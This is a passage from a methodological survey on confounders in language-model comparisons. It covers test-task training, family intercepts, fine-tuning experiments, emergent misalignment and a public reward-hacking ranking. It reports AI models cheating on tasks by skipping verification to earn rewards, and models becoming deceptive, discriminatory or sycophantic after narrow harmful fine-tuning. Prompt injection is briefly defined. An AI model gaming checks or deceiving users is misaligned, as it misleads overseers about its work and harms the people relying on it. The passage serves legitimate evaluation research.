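Pretraining data can distort comparisons even among models with no post-training. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied what happens when developers use knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, which is different from leaking the test questions. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

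They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They modeled accuracy A as

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

C is the pretraining compute, and cₑ is the point on the log scale at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

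The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each task. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. Pretraining compute still explained most of the variation in accuracy, so fine-tuning had not made the models equally good.

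To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The gap between these two groups was much like the one between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the gap between them.

The advantage of newer models also depended on the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models did not do significantly better than older ones when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models did much better. Memorization of the test questions probably doesn't explain this, since it should have helped in the original format too.

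The adjustment moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and by as many as 21. In the MMLU ranking, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar compute. Afterward, all three families followed almost the same trend.

Unequal preparation can also lead researchers to underestimate how well compute predicts what models can learn to do. Among the older models, a straight-line fit of MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after each model had trained on 64,000 task examples.

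The method needs access to each model's weights and enough relevant data, and it can be expensive. Correcting for a developer's private task data is also hard if nobody else can obtain similar data. Even a successful adjustment measures something different from the original ranking, because it compares what models can do after the same preparation. The unadjusted score is more useful for someone who wants to use a model without further training, provided the benchmark resembles the intended use.

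### The base model as a confounder

Fine-tuned versions of the same base model inherit its strengths and weaknesses. If researchers measure a property across many downloaded models, the base model may affect both the property and OOD accuracy. One way to control for this is to estimate a separate intercept for each family:

$$y_{ij} = a_j + b\,x_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where y is the accuracy of model i in family j, x is its property and aⱼ is the family's own starting level. Unlike the random shifts in a mixed-effects model, these intercepts may be related to the property, so a family can have both unusually high accuracy and an unusual amount of the property without biasing the slope b.

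Suppose three versions of one base model have property values of 3, 4 and 5 and accuracies of 50%, 51% and 52%. Three versions of a stronger base model have values of 6, 7 and 8 and accuracies of 70%, 71% and 72%. A single line fitted to all six models gives a gain of 5.4 percentage points for each unit of the property. Fitting a separate intercept for each base model gives a gain of 1 point, so the pooled estimate has the right sign but is more than five times too large.

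Giving each model family its own intercept removes only what is constant within a family. It doesn't control for differences in fine-tuning, and it can't measure the effect of a property that pretraining fixes for the whole family, such as the pretraining data. Comparing checkpoints of a single model, as Boglioni and colleagues did, has the same limitation. Errors also overlap between families, so separate intercepts don't make the families independent.

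A controlled experiment can go further by giving several base models the same fine-tuning. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters. For their main analysis, they fine-tuned each of ten base models on each of ten datasets, using 1,000 examples per dataset, and measured how much each benchmark score changed from the base model's.

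Models in the same family gained from similar datasets, even versions of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further on Chinese or Japanese text. When Harada and colleagues mapped the fine-tuned models by the probabilities they assign to text, the overall layout followed the model family rather than the fine-tuning data. Two datasets could also complement each other in one model and conflict in another. A single slope for all families, as in the formula above, can therefore mislead even when each family has its own intercept.

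Harada and colleagues trained every base model on every dataset, so their experiment supports causal conclusions about the choice of dataset. It offers much less evidence about which traits of a dataset matter. Gains tended to be larger when the training text had lower perplexity, meaning that the base model predicted it better. But the datasets also differed in subject and style, and the researchers did not vary perplexity separately.

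### Emergent misalignment under one procedure

Emergent misalignment is an unwanted form of OOD generalization. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Earlier studies used different models, datasets and tests, which made their results hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to fine-tune eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets.

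The evaluation covered eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and excluded questions from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. Twelve of the datasets also had a control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the prompts alone were not enough to cause it.

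For each behavior b, the score compares the rate r in the fine-tuned model M′ with the rate in the original model M:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every counted answer shows the behavior. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the change in average score on three ordinary benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Average over behaviors | Deception | Capability |
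|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size explains little of this. Across the eight models, the Spearman correlation between the number of parameters and the average score is −0.12. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same score, although one is three times as large as the other.

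The deception scores look large partly because the models already had high deception rates before fine-tuning, between 46% and 70%. A score of 0.425 means a rise to 77% for a model that starts at 60%, but it would mean a rise to about 48% for one that starts at 10%.

The same training procedure can affect different models' weights differently. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weight matrices instead of the whole network. In Qwen3.8-27B, 48 of the 64 layers process sequences with a mechanism other than ordinary attention, and they did not apply LoRA to that mechanism. The model may therefore have scored near zero because the training changed it less, not because it resists misalignment. Training all its weights would help distinguish these explanations.

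The experiment is better evidence about the fine-tuning data than about the models. When the same model scores differently after training on a harmful dataset and on its control, the difference comes from the answers or from chance, and the study used only one training seed per combination. Different models also vary in many aspects of pretraining and earlier post-training. Gemma 4 was less susceptible than Gemma 3, for example, but the scores can't show which change was responsible.

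The choice of test also affects the comparison. Many earlier studies measured the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions. That measure ranked 21% of dataset pairs in the opposite order from the average over behaviors. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

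Language models can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, through in-context learning. Studies disagree about whether this generalizes better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement partly to unequal comparisons. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for only a single pass through the data.

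Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols. This let them define exactly which strings were out-of-distribution and made it very unlikely that a model had seen the data in pretraining. They gave both methods the same examples and no written instructions, then compared the methods, each at its best number of passes or repetitions.

They scored the two methods by testing whether a model gave higher probabilities to grammatical strings than to similar strings with errors. Comparing the raw probabilities would have been unfair, since these depend on the model's prompt and weights. A method can do well on this test even if all its probabilities are low.

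Across 18 models from six families, fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the training language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. The models scored similarly after fine-tuning, but their scores varied much more with in-context learning. A study of one family could therefore have reached an unrepresentative conclusion about the gap between the two methods.

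Fine-tuning and in-context learning generalized equally well to OOD data in the artificial languages, but this may not carry over to ordinary text. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the comparison on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalized better. Prior exposure to MNLI might explain the difference, but natural language also involves meaning, which the artificial languages leave out. The comparison matches data but not compute, because fine-tuning uses a lot of compute during training, while in-context learning uses a lot each time someone runs the model.

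### Rankings across developers

Public rankings of finished models have none of these controls. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a high score. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate over 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

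A model's developer partly predicts its rank, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. But developers rank differently on different tests. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat in training, when they earn rewards for passing a check without doing the task. This explanation is plausible, but the ranking can't test it because its models may differ in their pretraining data, the tasks and checks used in RL, and any later training against cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks that offer shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. A comparison of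 finished models from several developers has the same limitation, however many models it includes.

It is also unclear which scenarios are OOD for which model. As with training on the test task, a developer that trained its models on similar tasks could achieve a low rate without making them more honest elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same additional training, but outsiders can't do this when a developer keeps the weights private. The additional training would also change the behavior that the ranking is meant to describe.

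A company choosing an agent for tasks like Gray Swan's can still use the ranking, because it only needs to know how often each model cheats. A developer that wants to reduce cheating needs to know why models cheat, which requires a different experiment. For example, it could train copies of one base model on the same RL tasks with stricter or looser checks, and repeat each run with several seeds.
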